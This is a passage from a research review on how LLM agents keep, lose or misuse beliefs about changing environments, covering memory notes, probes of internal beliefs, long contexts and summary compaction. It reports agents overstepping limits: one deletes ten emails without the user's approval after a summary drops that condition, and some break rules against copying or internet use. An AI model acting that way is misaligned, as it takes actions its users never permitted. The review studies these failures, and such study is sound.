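Before the change in the file-system tasks, the notes of the 20 models contained 122 correct entries about folders that were going to be replaced. To check whether the agents had looked at the new folders, the researchers also searched the tool logs for readings that showed them and compared these with the notes.

| After which affected task | Notes correct | New folder read, notes not correct | No such reading found |
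|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13 | 8 | 101 |
| Second | 59 | 9 | 54 |
| Third | 91 | 17 | 14 |
| Fourth | 92 | 26 | 4 |

At first, most of the entries were wrong because the agent had not yet looked at the folder list, and some tasks may have given it little reason to. By the fourth task, 26 of the 30 remaining errors came after the agent had read the new folder. In 14 of those 26, the notes had been correct earlier but no longer contained the information. Qwen3.8-Max, for example, recorded new folder identifiers but omitted them two tasks later. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B saved new identifiers in one part of its notes and left the old ones in another.

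Agents were better at keeping facts that were still true than at correcting those that had changed. The notes had been right before the change in 487 cases from eight applications. In these cases, agents had corrected 21.5% of the changed facts after the first affected task and 64.6% after the fourth, while the share of unchanged facts that remained correct stayed between 88% and 91%.

Too much checking also kept one model from finishing a task. The task asked for four corrections to clinical-trial records, with a budget of 17 units. Each check used 5 units and each correction used 2. Nothing had changed yet, and all four models compared already had the necessary details in their notes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 made the four corrections without checking. Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro checked one record that its notes had marked as doubtful and still made all four. GPT-5.4 checked three records and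 had enough left for only one correction.

Each model completed each series only once under each condition, so small differences between models may be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra judged all the notes, including its own. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed with about 99% of its decisions, but GPT-6.1 Sol was also one of the models tested and comes from the same company.

### What constant checking would achieve

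An agent that checked its environment again before every action would do no better than chance in TicToc and would run out of budget in ReScopeBench. In SentinelBench it might pass many tasks but use several times the necessary resources. Gaia2 doesn't penalise extra reads, but time would pass during each one. In the browser cases the agent would still buy the $700 ticket, because the price changes after its last check. A model that had learned from TicToc when to check would make the same mistake.

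The experiments also cover short delays much better than long ones. TicToc's gaps of days and months exist only as timestamps in a text, and ReScopeBench schedules its changes by task number instead of by time. SentinelBench has a service that changes in real time while the agent waits, but for 40 minutes at most. None of these experiments lets several real hours pass after an agent's observation while other people use the same service.

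## Experiments that read out what an agent believes

The tool logs in ReScopeBench showed whether an agent had read the new information, but not what it believed afterward. Some researchers therefore try to measure the belief itself at chosen points in a run, such as just before and just after an observation.

### Asking the model and decoding its activations

The simplest way to find out what an agent believes is to ask it. The evaluator adds a question such as "Is the key in the box?" to the agent's history and records the answer, or compares the scores the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer. The other way adds nothing to the text and uses the model's activations, which are long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. The evaluator trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact about the environment from these numbers. If the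 probe also works on new cases, the activations contain that fact in some form.

Asking an agent what it believes can change what it does next if the question and answer stay in its context. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied three open-weight models in games with hidden information. When they wrote a model's own decoded beliefs into its prompt, its choice of moves changed a lot, though not consistently for the better. An evaluator can avoid affecting the run by asking in a copy of the conversation. But the answer then comes from a separate computation, in which the model may work out something it ignored when it acted.

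In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b find its way through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three cases where it tried to walk into a wall, they asked it about the same position, and it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Three cases can't show how common this is, but they do show that a correct answer doesn't prove the agent used the information.

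A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. For four of the five hidden facts that Sobotka and colleagues tested, such as an opponent's card, probes were more accurate than the models' own answers. In the grid, however, the model always answered correctly whether a neighbouring square was blocked on 15 matched positions, while the probes made mistakes. Probe accuracy also depended on timing. A probe placed the agent within one square of its true position 95.5% of the time before the model had reasoned about its move, but only 60.8% of the time afterwards.

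The main weakness of probes is that they can detect a fact in the activations that doesn't influence what the agent does. To test for influence, Sobotka and colleagues shifted the activations in the direction that the probe associated with a different belief. In simple two-player games, the models' choices then moved towards those that suited the new belief in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. The models also left much of the decoded information unused, since the best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

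Okcu and colleagues had even less success with such pushes. From activations late in the reasoning, they could predict how decided the model was, but pushing those activations towards a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push did. But when they added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model usually switched to it. They point out that the failed pushes don't prove the model doesn't use this information, because a different intervention might have worked.

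Neither study includes an outdated observation. The grid agent sees the whole current grid at each step and has no history, and the opponents in the two-player games never change their strategy. The results are about how far to trust a readout of an agent's beliefs.

### Household agents that overlook what they see

Wang and colleagues' evidence for belief inertia comes from the first method. They used ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation in which an agent might have to put a clean apple in the fridge. Some of their agents had learned from expert runs and others through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. They collected 100 cases, drawn from both kinds of agent, in which the agent's reasoning about its next action ignored the observation it had just received.

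For each case, they added a yes-or-no question about the overlooked fact to the history and compared the model's scores, ℓ, for the two answers. Because some questions invite a "yes" or a "no" whatever has happened, they subtracted the difference that the same question produces without any history:

β = [ℓ(yes, with history) − ℓ(no, with history)] − [ℓ(yes, no history) − ℓ(no, no history)]

They then reversed the sign if the true answer was no, so that a positive value means a correct belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the knife is on the table, so the correct answer is "yes". With the history, the model scores "yes" at 2.0 and "no" at 3.5. Without it, the model scores "yes" at 1.0 and "no" at 1.2. Then β = (2.0 − 3.5) − (1.0 − 1.2) = −1.3, and the model leans towards the wrong answer.

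Before the action, the readings were near zero, so the agents had no firm belief either way. After the action, but before its result was in the history, the readings became strongly negative. Adding the result raised them slightly, but they stayed negative for both kinds of agent.

The strong belief in the middle is a prediction, and the failure is that the observation hardly changes it, not that the prediction was wrong. However, Wang and colleagues chose these cases because the agent had ignored the observation, so a wrong belief at the last point is close to guaranteed. The curves do show that the wrong belief appears at the same time as the action. There are no curves for cases in which an agent took in a surprising observation. If equally strong wrong predictions came before those observations too, the strength of a prediction would not explain why agents ignored the observations in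 the chosen cases.

The readings seem to capture what the agents reasoned from. In a check on 100 sampled cases, they matched the agent's next written thought 96% of the time when the thought implied "no" and 92% of the time when it implied "yes". Belief inertia persisted in 95% of the cases when the history contained only the last two turns, including the overlooked observation, so a crowded context doesn't explain the lapses.

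To test whether the wrong belief caused the wrong action, the researchers added a correct description of the environment to the end of the history. The readings became positive, and both kinds of agent completed more tasks. So the agents could act on the information when it was stated explicitly, although the description may also have contained more information than the observation they had overlooked.

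The paper's remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, does not need access to the true state. At each step the agent writes down what it expected its last action to do, compares this with the observation, and writes a short updated description of the situation. Like other systems that keep a written belief state, Estimate-Verify-Update gives the model a text to correct. The paper presents the estimate as a prediction made before the agent processes the observation, but the observation is already in the prompt, so the agent can see the outcome it is supposed to predict.

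The table shows success rates without and with the remedy on task types that the trained agents had not seen in training. VirtualHome simulates household activities, and ScienceWorld simulates school science experiments.

| Agent | ALFWorld (%) | VirtualHome (%) | ScienceWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted to reason before each action | 47.6 → 49.8 | 12.8 → 13.6 | 57.8 → 60.9 |
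| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on expert runs | 50.7 → 56.7 | 20.0 → 34.4 | 13.7 → 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 70.8 → 79.1 | 24.8 → 36.0 | 52.8 → 70.8 |

The small trained models gained much more than the large prompted one, which completed just one more of the 125 VirtualHome tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain the gains. When DeepSeek had to reflect several times before acting, it used more reasoning tokens than with the remedy but completed only 46.3% of the ALFWorld tasks.

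Wang and colleagues also repeated their readings on the 100 cases with the remedy in place. The values rose above zero, and rose most after the agent wrote its updated description. That description already contained the answer to the question, so the reading mostly confirms that the description was correct.

*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested beliefs that had become outdated, whereas the agents in these earlier cases held on to expectations that may never have been true. Agents explored several rooms and had to write out a map of the objects along the way. The researchers then moved or turned some of the objects and let the agents explore again. Agents tended to keep the old coordinates even after they had directly observed the new layout, and this problem was much worse when they worked from images than from text.

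### Disagreement between harnesses

The same model may form different beliefs about the same task in different harnesses. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (Yi and Song, 2027) compares an unfiltered harness with five others on eight small coding tasks.

The model starts from each harness's view of the same initial record. It writes a structured statement of its belief, imagines how the task will continue, and updates the statement between 1 and 20 times. The distance between two harnesses is measured between their final statements, on a scale from 0 (the same) to 1. The state of the task (progress, risk and whether the agent can still recover) counts for 30% of the distance, the list of constraints and the numerical forecasts for 25% each, the expected type of failure for 15%, and the recommended next action for 5%.

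The table shows the distance from the unfiltered harness after different numbers of updates.

| Harness | What it changes | 1 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | Adds parsed error messages and summaries | 0.404 | 0.457 | 0.494 | 0.482 | 0.479 |
| Risk-gated | Blocks risky actions and records the block | 0.368 | 0.365 | 0.454 | 0.430 | 0.484 |
| Repair-heavy | Shows repairs but compresses the failures before them | 0.436 | 0.379 | 0.394 | 0.387 | 0.413 |
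| Verification-selective | Keeps test evidence for only some steps | 0.420 | 0.413 | 0.474 | 0.409 | 0.426 |
| Cost-aware | Leaves out expensive checks | 0.425 | 0.381 | 0.430 | 0.388 | 0.431 |

No row increases steadily, and the repair-heavy harness ends closer to the unfiltered one than it began. This fits poorly with the common view that an agent's beliefs about its environment become less accurate as a task goes on. In the model by Yu and colleagues, for example, stale records accumulate with every edit.

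The experiment is a weak test of that view because all the steps are imagined. The agent runs no commands and receives no new observations, so nothing it has read becomes false. The distance also starts high, which leaves it limited room to grow. After a single update, the constraint lists hardly overlapped and the recommended actions already counted as completely different. These two components contribute about 0.30 to the average distance of 0.41.

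Part of that disagreement may just be wording. The action score compares the first eight tokens of each recommendation, so "run the tests" and "execute the test suite" would count as different actions. Far fewer recommendations disagreed when Yi and Song sorted them into six broad categories. In the quarter of pairs whose beliefs about the task state, failures and numbers were most alike, 28% recommended different categories of action, compared with 59.5% in the quarter whose beliefs differed most. The paper doesn't report how much two runs of the same harness differ when only the random seed changes, which would show how much of the disagreement is ordinary variation.

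One component, the distance between the numerical forecasts, did drift. It rose from 0.04 after one update to 0.13 after twenty, too little to show in the total. The paper's appendix gives a proof that part of the distance cannot shrink on average once a harness has blocked an action. But the proof assumes that the average change at each step is never negative, which is almost the same as the conclusion. In the paper's main experiment, that part of the distance fell from 0.179 to 0.154 for the risk-gated harness between three and five updates.

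Other evidence suggests that beliefs can deteriorate over time in a way this comparison would miss. Sobotka and colleagues measured how much a model's belief about its opponent changed after each round. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and another type 40%. Each time the opponent plays A, the odds that it is the first type should double, whether in round 2 or round 12. The beliefs decoded from Llama 3.1 changed by about the right amount in early rounds but by too little in later ones. If a model reacted too weakly to new evidence under both harnesses, the distance between its beliefs under one and under the other might not grow.

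The larger difficulty is that the distance compares the agent's beliefs under two harnesses with each other, not with the truth. If the shop's agent believes under both harnesses that the threshold is 100 when it is 50, the distance is zero and both beliefs are wrong. A large distance is somewhat more informative, because the measure obeys the triangle inequality and so two beliefs that are 0.4 apart cannot both be less than 0.2 from the truth. But the distance doesn't show which belief is further off, and after imagined steps there is no real state to compare them with.

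More evidence can even increase the distance between the harnesses' beliefs. When Yi and Song restored the failed attempts that the repair-heavy harness compresses, its distance from the unfiltered harness rose from 0.40 to 0.53. They also tried to reconcile the harnesses by majority vote and averaging. This made the beliefs somewhat more alike, but not necessarily more accurate, because a majority can be wrong.

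### An old map beside the current view

In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) control every square of the environment, so they can compare an agent's behaviour with the truth. Their agents cross a frozen lake, an 8-by-8 grid of safe ice and deadly holes. Each agent's memory holds 64 notes, one per square, such as "SAFE at (2,5)". All the notes are true at first, but then some squares change. At every step, the prompt shows the full current grid alongside the old notes.

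The table gives results for changes in clusters, which made about nine of the 64 notes false. Each cell shows the percentage of 250 runs in which the agent reached the goal and the percentage in which it fell into a hole. In the remaining runs it used up its 50 steps. For the filtered notes, the model first checked the notes against the current grid in batches of ten, and the harness removed those the model marked as stale.

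| Model | No notes: goal / died | All notes: goal / died | Filtered notes: goal / died |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.8 / 28.0 | 14.4 / 74.4 | 32.8 / 31.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 / 30.0 | 40.4 / 49.6 | 49.6 / 31.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.0 / 8.0 | 80.0 / 12.0 | 82.0 / 10.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 83.2 / 1.6 | 74.8 / 21.6 | 83.2 / 10.0 |

On one map, GPT-4o with all its notes walked straight to a square marked safe in one of them and died on its ninth step, although the grid in its prompt showed a hole there. Without that note, it went around the hole and reached the goal in 26 steps. With no notes at all, it avoided the holes but wandered until it ran out of steps.

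Stale notes did the most harm to GPT-4o and hardly affected Qwen. Filtering removed much of the harm, but having no notes was often as good or better, partly because true notes in this design only repeat what the current grid already shows. An agent that sees only part of its surroundings would lose more by discarding its memory. GLM was an exception when squares changed during the run, reaching the goal more often with all its notes (96.8%) than without any (93.2%).

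Sun and Zhang then gave the filter perfect labels of which notes were stale. GPT-4o's success rate stayed within 2 percentage points of its rate with the ordinary filter. The difference was not statistically significant, but as they note, this doesn't prove the two filters equivalent. One reason for the small difference is that GPT-4o's own judgements were already good, so few labels needed correcting. GPT-4o also failed in 71% of runs without notes, so it has trouble finding a safe route even without misleading memories.

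The paper also concludes that GPT-4o sometimes stepped into a hole after the filter had removed the false note about it, because every such death occurred in a run where the filter's F1 score, which combines missed notes and false alarms, was above 0.9. But a filter that misses one of nine stale notes and raises no false alarms scores 0.94, and the missed note could be the fatal one. The paper's appendix attributes most of the failures with filtered notes to missed notes or long detours.

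### Missing information and unused information

An agent that hasn't looked at its environment since a change has to look again to get the new information. On the frozen lake, looking again would only return the grid already in the prompt. Removing false notes cut GPT-4o's death rate from 74.4% to 31.6%, even though it added no new information.

It can be hard to tell which problem an agent has, even when the environment is fully visible. In a version of the lake experiment that showed the grid as an image, GLM-5.1 judged whether notes describing a square as safe were stale. It marked them as stale 4.5% of the time when the square was a hole and 5.0% of the time when it was ice. In one case it wrote that the image "clearly shows" light blue ice where there was a hole. Partly because Qwen could read the same images well, Sun and Zhang conclude that GLM-5.1 let its memory override the image.

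But a model that can't read the squares would also rely on its notes. In a small trial with images and no notes, GLM never reached the goal, though it almost always did with a text grid. This suggests that it was failing to read the images rather than ignoring what they showed. A more direct test would be to ask it to describe single squares with no notes in the prompt.

When GPT-4o had a text grid and judged its notes ten at a time, it found 98% of the stale ones if the changes were scattered. When it had the same notes and grid but was not asked to compare them, it died in 46.8% of runs, against 29.2% without notes. An evaluator who had only asked GPT-4o which notes were stale would have credited it with knowledge that it often failed to apply. The form of the request also mattered, since GPT-4o still died in 42.4% of runs when it had to check all 64 notes in a single pass before setting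 out, compared with 21.6% when it checked them in batches of ten.

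## Experiments on long contexts and on summarising them

In the frozen lake task, the whole prompt was a small grid and 64 notes. In a long task, the fact an agent needs may be one line among hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the agent can get it wrong even if its environment hasn't changed.

### Longer contexts in an unchanged environment

In the best-known early result, *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues showed that models tend to underuse information in the middle of a long input. *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report from the database company Chroma, tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

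*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on maths, coding and question-answering tasks. Although the models could retrieve all the relevant information, their performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew. It fell by a similar amount when the evidence was directly before the question. As a remedy, the paper suggests having the model recite the evidence before it tries to solve the problem.

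*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measures how context length affects agents. The researchers took 15 office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails into a spreadsheet, and built replicas of the services involved so that they could add more content to them. The instructions stay the same while the text the agent has to read grows from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of the 75 runs at each length that ended in the correct final state.

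| Model | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium reasoning) | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

These declines overstate the effect of length alone. A website with more courses also has more exams to match and more chances for a mistake, and the longest version doesn't fit in Claude's 200,000-token window, so the harness cut off the earliest text. The models date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

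In some of the failures, the agent was wrong about an environment that had not changed. One agent had to list every product that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100 of more than 200, found no match and stopped, as though it had seen the whole catalogue. Another agent correctly read a machine's vibration value as 1.61 and later wrote down 2.46.

When GPT-5.2 could write code that called the other tools and returned only the final result, its score at 128K rose from 38.7% to 49.3%. Less text entered its context, which probably helped, but code is also better at working through a catalogue page by page.

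*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of context length. Nine older models tracked account balances, a variable or an edited string through 2 to 32 operations. They received the operations one at a time with the full history, one at a time with a shortened history and a carried-forward state, or all in one message. In all three versions, success fell as the number of operations grew, and it fell fastest with the shortened history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline. However, shortening the history also removed some of the model's own earlier work, and 32 short operations fill only a small part of a context window. The result is a good reason not to cut the history carelessly, but it doesn't show that 100,000 extra tokens would do no harm.

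### A running total with the plan supplied

An agent that fails a long task may have planned badly or lacked knowledge. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ruled out both explanations with a simple task. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total and reports the new total.

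The scoring separates new mistakes from inherited ones. Suppose the total is 40 and the next word is worth −12, but the model reports 30 instead of 28. That turn counts as wrong. If the word after that is worth 5 and the model reports 35, that turn counts as correct, because the model added 5 to its own previous total. A second score, task accuracy, requires every turn so far to be correct.

Sinha and colleagues first tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families that answered without reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models lasted longer, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers or adding pairs of numbers as separate tasks, so most of the errors came from having to keep the total up to date while looking up numbers.

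Accuracy on single turns also declined as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier answers are correct, any decline must come from length. Smaller models became less accurate even then, but the accuracy of models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed almost perfect.

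Adding errors to the history made even the largest of these models less accurate. The score doesn't penalise a model for carrying forward a wrong total, so the models must have been making new mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They argue that training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and that the most likely continuation of a history full of mistakes is another mistake.

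Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to solve the task rather than continue the text. Another is that the harness removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they began reasoning afresh each turn. Their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

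Reasoning also let models handle far more words in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words at 80% accuracy. With reasoning, the maximum was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these models are from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of the limits of current ones.

Two simple remedies had mixed results. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped Gemma 3 12B, but this works because a running total depends only on the last value. An agent that still needed a file it had read an hour earlier would lose the file's contents. Asking models to recheck the total at every turn helped the Gemma models early on but filled their context sooner, and the Qwen models sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

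The evidence that self-conditioning affects real agents is weaker. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those in GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. In many of these failures, the agent repeated an earlier mistake. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because it can't find a better action, and nobody reran these cases with the earlier mistakes removed from the history.

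### From error rates to finished tasks

If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, 100 steps all succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The number of steps at which the chance of a flawless run falls to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5, this gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Improving per-step accuracy by just 0.9 percentage points therefore makes a task ten times as long feasible.

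The formula assumes that an agent never corrects an error and that one error doesn't affect the next. Real agents break both assumptions. If an agent noticed and repaired half of its errors in time, the error rate would fall from 1% to 0.5%, and a 100-step task would succeed about 61% of the time.

Agents recover from errors quite often. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error also recovered from 56.8% of their later errors, and from 76.0% of later errors of the same type. They may not have learned from the first recovery, since agents that recover once may simply be more capable or have easier tasks. Errors that an agent doesn't repair can still prevent it from finishing its task.

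An error can also make later errors more likely. Suppose the error rate is 1% until the first mistake and 5% afterwards. The chance of a flawless 100-step run is still 37%, because the higher rate applies only to runs that have already gone wrong, but the expected number of errors rises from 1 to about 2.5. A decline caused by length also affects runs that have had no errors. If the error rate doubles from 1% to 2% after step 50, the chance of a flawless run falls to about 22%.

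Mistakes in the context also affect models newer than those in the running-total experiment. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 38% worse in maths and 40% worse in coding when their context contained mistakes. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes small-model agents that repeat a tool call that has just failed. Removing the failed call from the context would take away the text these agents copy, but also the error message explaining what went wrong.

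### True facts left unused and false facts used

When the shop's agent gets the threshold wrong, it may have overlooked the new value in its context or relied on the old one. In LOCA-bench, the agent did not use the correct vibration reading even though it was in the context. This is an example of overlooking a value, because there was no older reading to rely on instead.

*When Old Facts Return* (2026) found that mentioning an old value can lead a model to answer with it, even when the context correctly and clearly marks which value is current. The model answered 130 questions about current values. When its context contained only those values, it was right 95.4% of the time and gave an outdated value 0.8% of the time. When the context instead gave each value as "was A; is now B", accuracy fell to 84.6% and outdated answers rose to 14.6%.

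In a separate set of 40 synthetic questions, a model that received only an outdated summary never answered correctly and gave the outdated answer 47.5% of the time. When it received the current source instead, it answered correctly 97.5% of the time. With the summary, the current source and a warning, it answered every question correctly. An old record may do little harm if the harness marks it clearly enough, although the two sets of questions are too different to compare directly.

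The remedies differ as well. Having a model recite the relevant evidence makes it more likely to use a true fact, but if the model recites the old threshold, it may rely on it even more. Deleting old values prevents this but doesn't help a model that overlooks the new ones.

### What summaries leave out

Compaction can also remove the true fact from the context entirely. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) measures this loss by asking a model about the original facts when it has only the summary, and comparing its accuracy at different degrees of compression. It describes exact numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions as the first details lost.

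Summarising is especially likely to lose dates. In *The Sleeping Agent* (2026), a study of summarised conversations, only 3.05% of time expressions survived word for word, compared with about 8% of names and 5% of mentions of events, though some of the other dates may have been paraphrased. Adding one sentence to the summarising prompt raised accuracy on questions about time by 31 percentage points and hardly affected accuracy on other questions.

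An old reading saved without its date can look like a permanent fact, as the test-coverage figure does in Anthropic's example summary. If the shop's agent records that the free-shipping threshold was 100 at 9:14, it has a reason to check again in the afternoon, but not if it records only "free-shipping threshold: 100". *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) examines the same problem in systems that save facts about users. It also cites research in which a system dropped the hedges from tentative reports when storing them, and the agent later acted on the reports as facts.

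Some prompts instruct the summarising model to remove outdated material. The prompt for the agent OpenClaw, reproduced in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), includes an instruction to prune details that are "stale, duplicate, or superseded". This can work if the conversation shows that a value has changed. After a silent change, the model has no information that would identify the old value as outdated.

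A fact can survive many rewrites of a summary and then be lost because it is near the end. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tracks a user's favourite skincare brand through a summary that GPT-6 Luna kept rewriting. The brand appeared at word 136 of 340 after session 8, and at word 1,164 of 1,255 by session 30. The next five rewrites were too long, so the system cut between 159 and 630 words from the end of each, and the brand was lost. By session 50, the summary's only line about skincare concerned the user's niece.

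Codex itself warns users that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate", as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes.

### Good scores, lost instructions

More recent measurements suggest that strong models can cope with many compactions if they can reread their work. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents reproduce research papers, rebuild programs without the source code and train small language models. They varied the context length that triggered compaction between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run.

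Claude Opus 4.6's and GPT-5.4's scores hardly changed with the setting. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on the research papers at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 or more. No other compaction method did reliably better than having the model summarise its own work, even when the harness also saved the full history to a file. Salle and colleagues used only a few tasks from each benchmark and ran each configuration twice, so they could have missed small effects.

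The summaries preserved instructions less well than scores. The program-rebuilding tasks came with three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet and don't derive the new program from the old one. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the models were instructed to include constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out 2.73 rules on average, and Claude Opus 4.6's left out 0.51.

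Salle and colleagues attribute the contrast to where the information is stored. The agent can recover its progress by rereading files, which also shows it their current contents. The rules were only in the first message, so once a summary left them out, nothing restored them. Some agents did break the rules, but they started before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they began.

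In 44 real coding sessions, summaries kept 81% of 269 instructions from users. They dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports much heavier losses, with at most 28.6% of such side constraints surviving in one set of coding tasks. It mainly tests constraints about how to proceed, the kind that summaries also lost most often in the real sessions.

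In one of its examples, prompted by a reported incident with a real inbox, a user asks an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. The agent complies at first. The summary then omits this condition and describes the task as deleting promotional emails. When the user asks the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval.

### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

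A harness usually pauses the agent during compaction and then resumes it from the summary, so nobody can see what the agent would have done with the full history. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent continue with the full context while a second process writes the summary. In that time, the agent completes an average of 3.7 steps on SWE-bench Verified and 2.1 on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches. A judge model then checks whether the summary contains the facts the agent used in those steps and supports the same plan. If it doesn't, the system repairs the summary before the agent switches to it.

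About 90% of the failures were omissions from the summary. In one search, the agent had three candidates for a first name and had partly verified "Tom", the correct one. The summary listed only the other two, and the agent never returned to Tom. Less often, a summary added something false. One agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another, but the instruction in its summary was to remove the function everywhere.

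Chen and colleagues compared Slipstream with ordinary compaction in 12 combinations of model, benchmark and compaction point, and it raised the success rate in all of them, by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points. The largest gains were on SWE-bench Verified, where Qwen3.5-9B went from 22.0% to 30.8% when compaction began at 6,000 tokens. With this model, writing the summary in parallel but accepting it unchecked brought no clear gain, so the check seems to have produced the improvement. Both models were fairly small, and they compacted at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, far more often than in the experiments by Salle and colleagues. The gains may be smaller for a strong model that compacts rarely.

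The check also covers only the near future. On SWE-bench Verified, 88% of the errors that summaries caused first became visible within three steps. But if a summary leaves out that the agent has already emailed a supplier, and the agent doesn't deal with that supplier again for 50 steps, the judge is unlikely to catch the omission.

The check also doesn't compare the summary with the environment. If the threshold is 100 in the old context but is now 50 in the file, the agent's next steps and the summary will probably both use 100, and the judge will find them consistent. The judge could catch the error only if the agent happened to reread the file in those few steps.

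### Masking old observations

Observation masking is a simpler method in which the harness clears every tool result older than a fixed number of turns and keeps the agent's reasoning and actions. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared masking with summaries on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Both methods left the last ten turns unchanged. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

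| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 ($1.12) | 15.0 ($0.55) | 16.0 ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0 ($0.51) | 24.6 ($0.46) | 24.8 ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 ($1.29) | 54.8 ($0.61) | 53.8 ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 ($0.41) | 35.6 ($0.18) | 36.0 ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4 ($0.56) | 36.4 ($0.24) | 31.4 ($0.25) |

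Masking cut the cost by about half in four of the five rows and solved roughly as many tasks as summaries did. Only Gemini with reasoning solved significantly fewer tasks than it did with its full history, and the drop was larger with summaries than with masking. The right number of turns depends on the harness. Ten turns worked well in SWE-agent but did much worse in a smaller trial with OpenHands, where masking matched summaries only after Lindenbauer and colleagues tuned the number.

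Masking goes only by age. If the agent reads a file and edits it two turns later, the old version stays in the context for several more turns, while a correct reading from 11 turns ago is gone. (Yu and colleagues compare their system, StateTape, with both methods.)

Even so, a visible gap may have an advantage over a summary. Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, counted how often Kimi K2.7 reread files it had already opened. With its full history, it did so 10.9 times per task. Three methods that discard old tool results added 3.8 to 5.0 rereads, while summaries added 2.35. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an agent is less likely to go back to the source when it has a plausible paraphrase. The summary may also have contained what the agent needed, making a reread unnecessary as long as the files hadn't changed. If someone else had been editing them, the agents with gaps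 in their context would have seen the new contents more often.

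## Long simulated tasks in which agents lose track of what they have done

An agent that runs a business has to know which orders it has placed, what it has paid for and which goods have arrived. In a simulated business, a program records all of this for every day of trading, so researchers can follow an agent through months of simulated time and find the point where its beliefs became wrong.

### A vending machine business

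In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave agents $500 and one vending machine with a fee of $2 a day. The agent finds wholesalers with a search engine and orders by email. The goods arrive a few days later, and the agent gets an email when they are in storage. A second agent does the physical work, following written instructions to move goods from storage to the machine, collect the cash and set prices.

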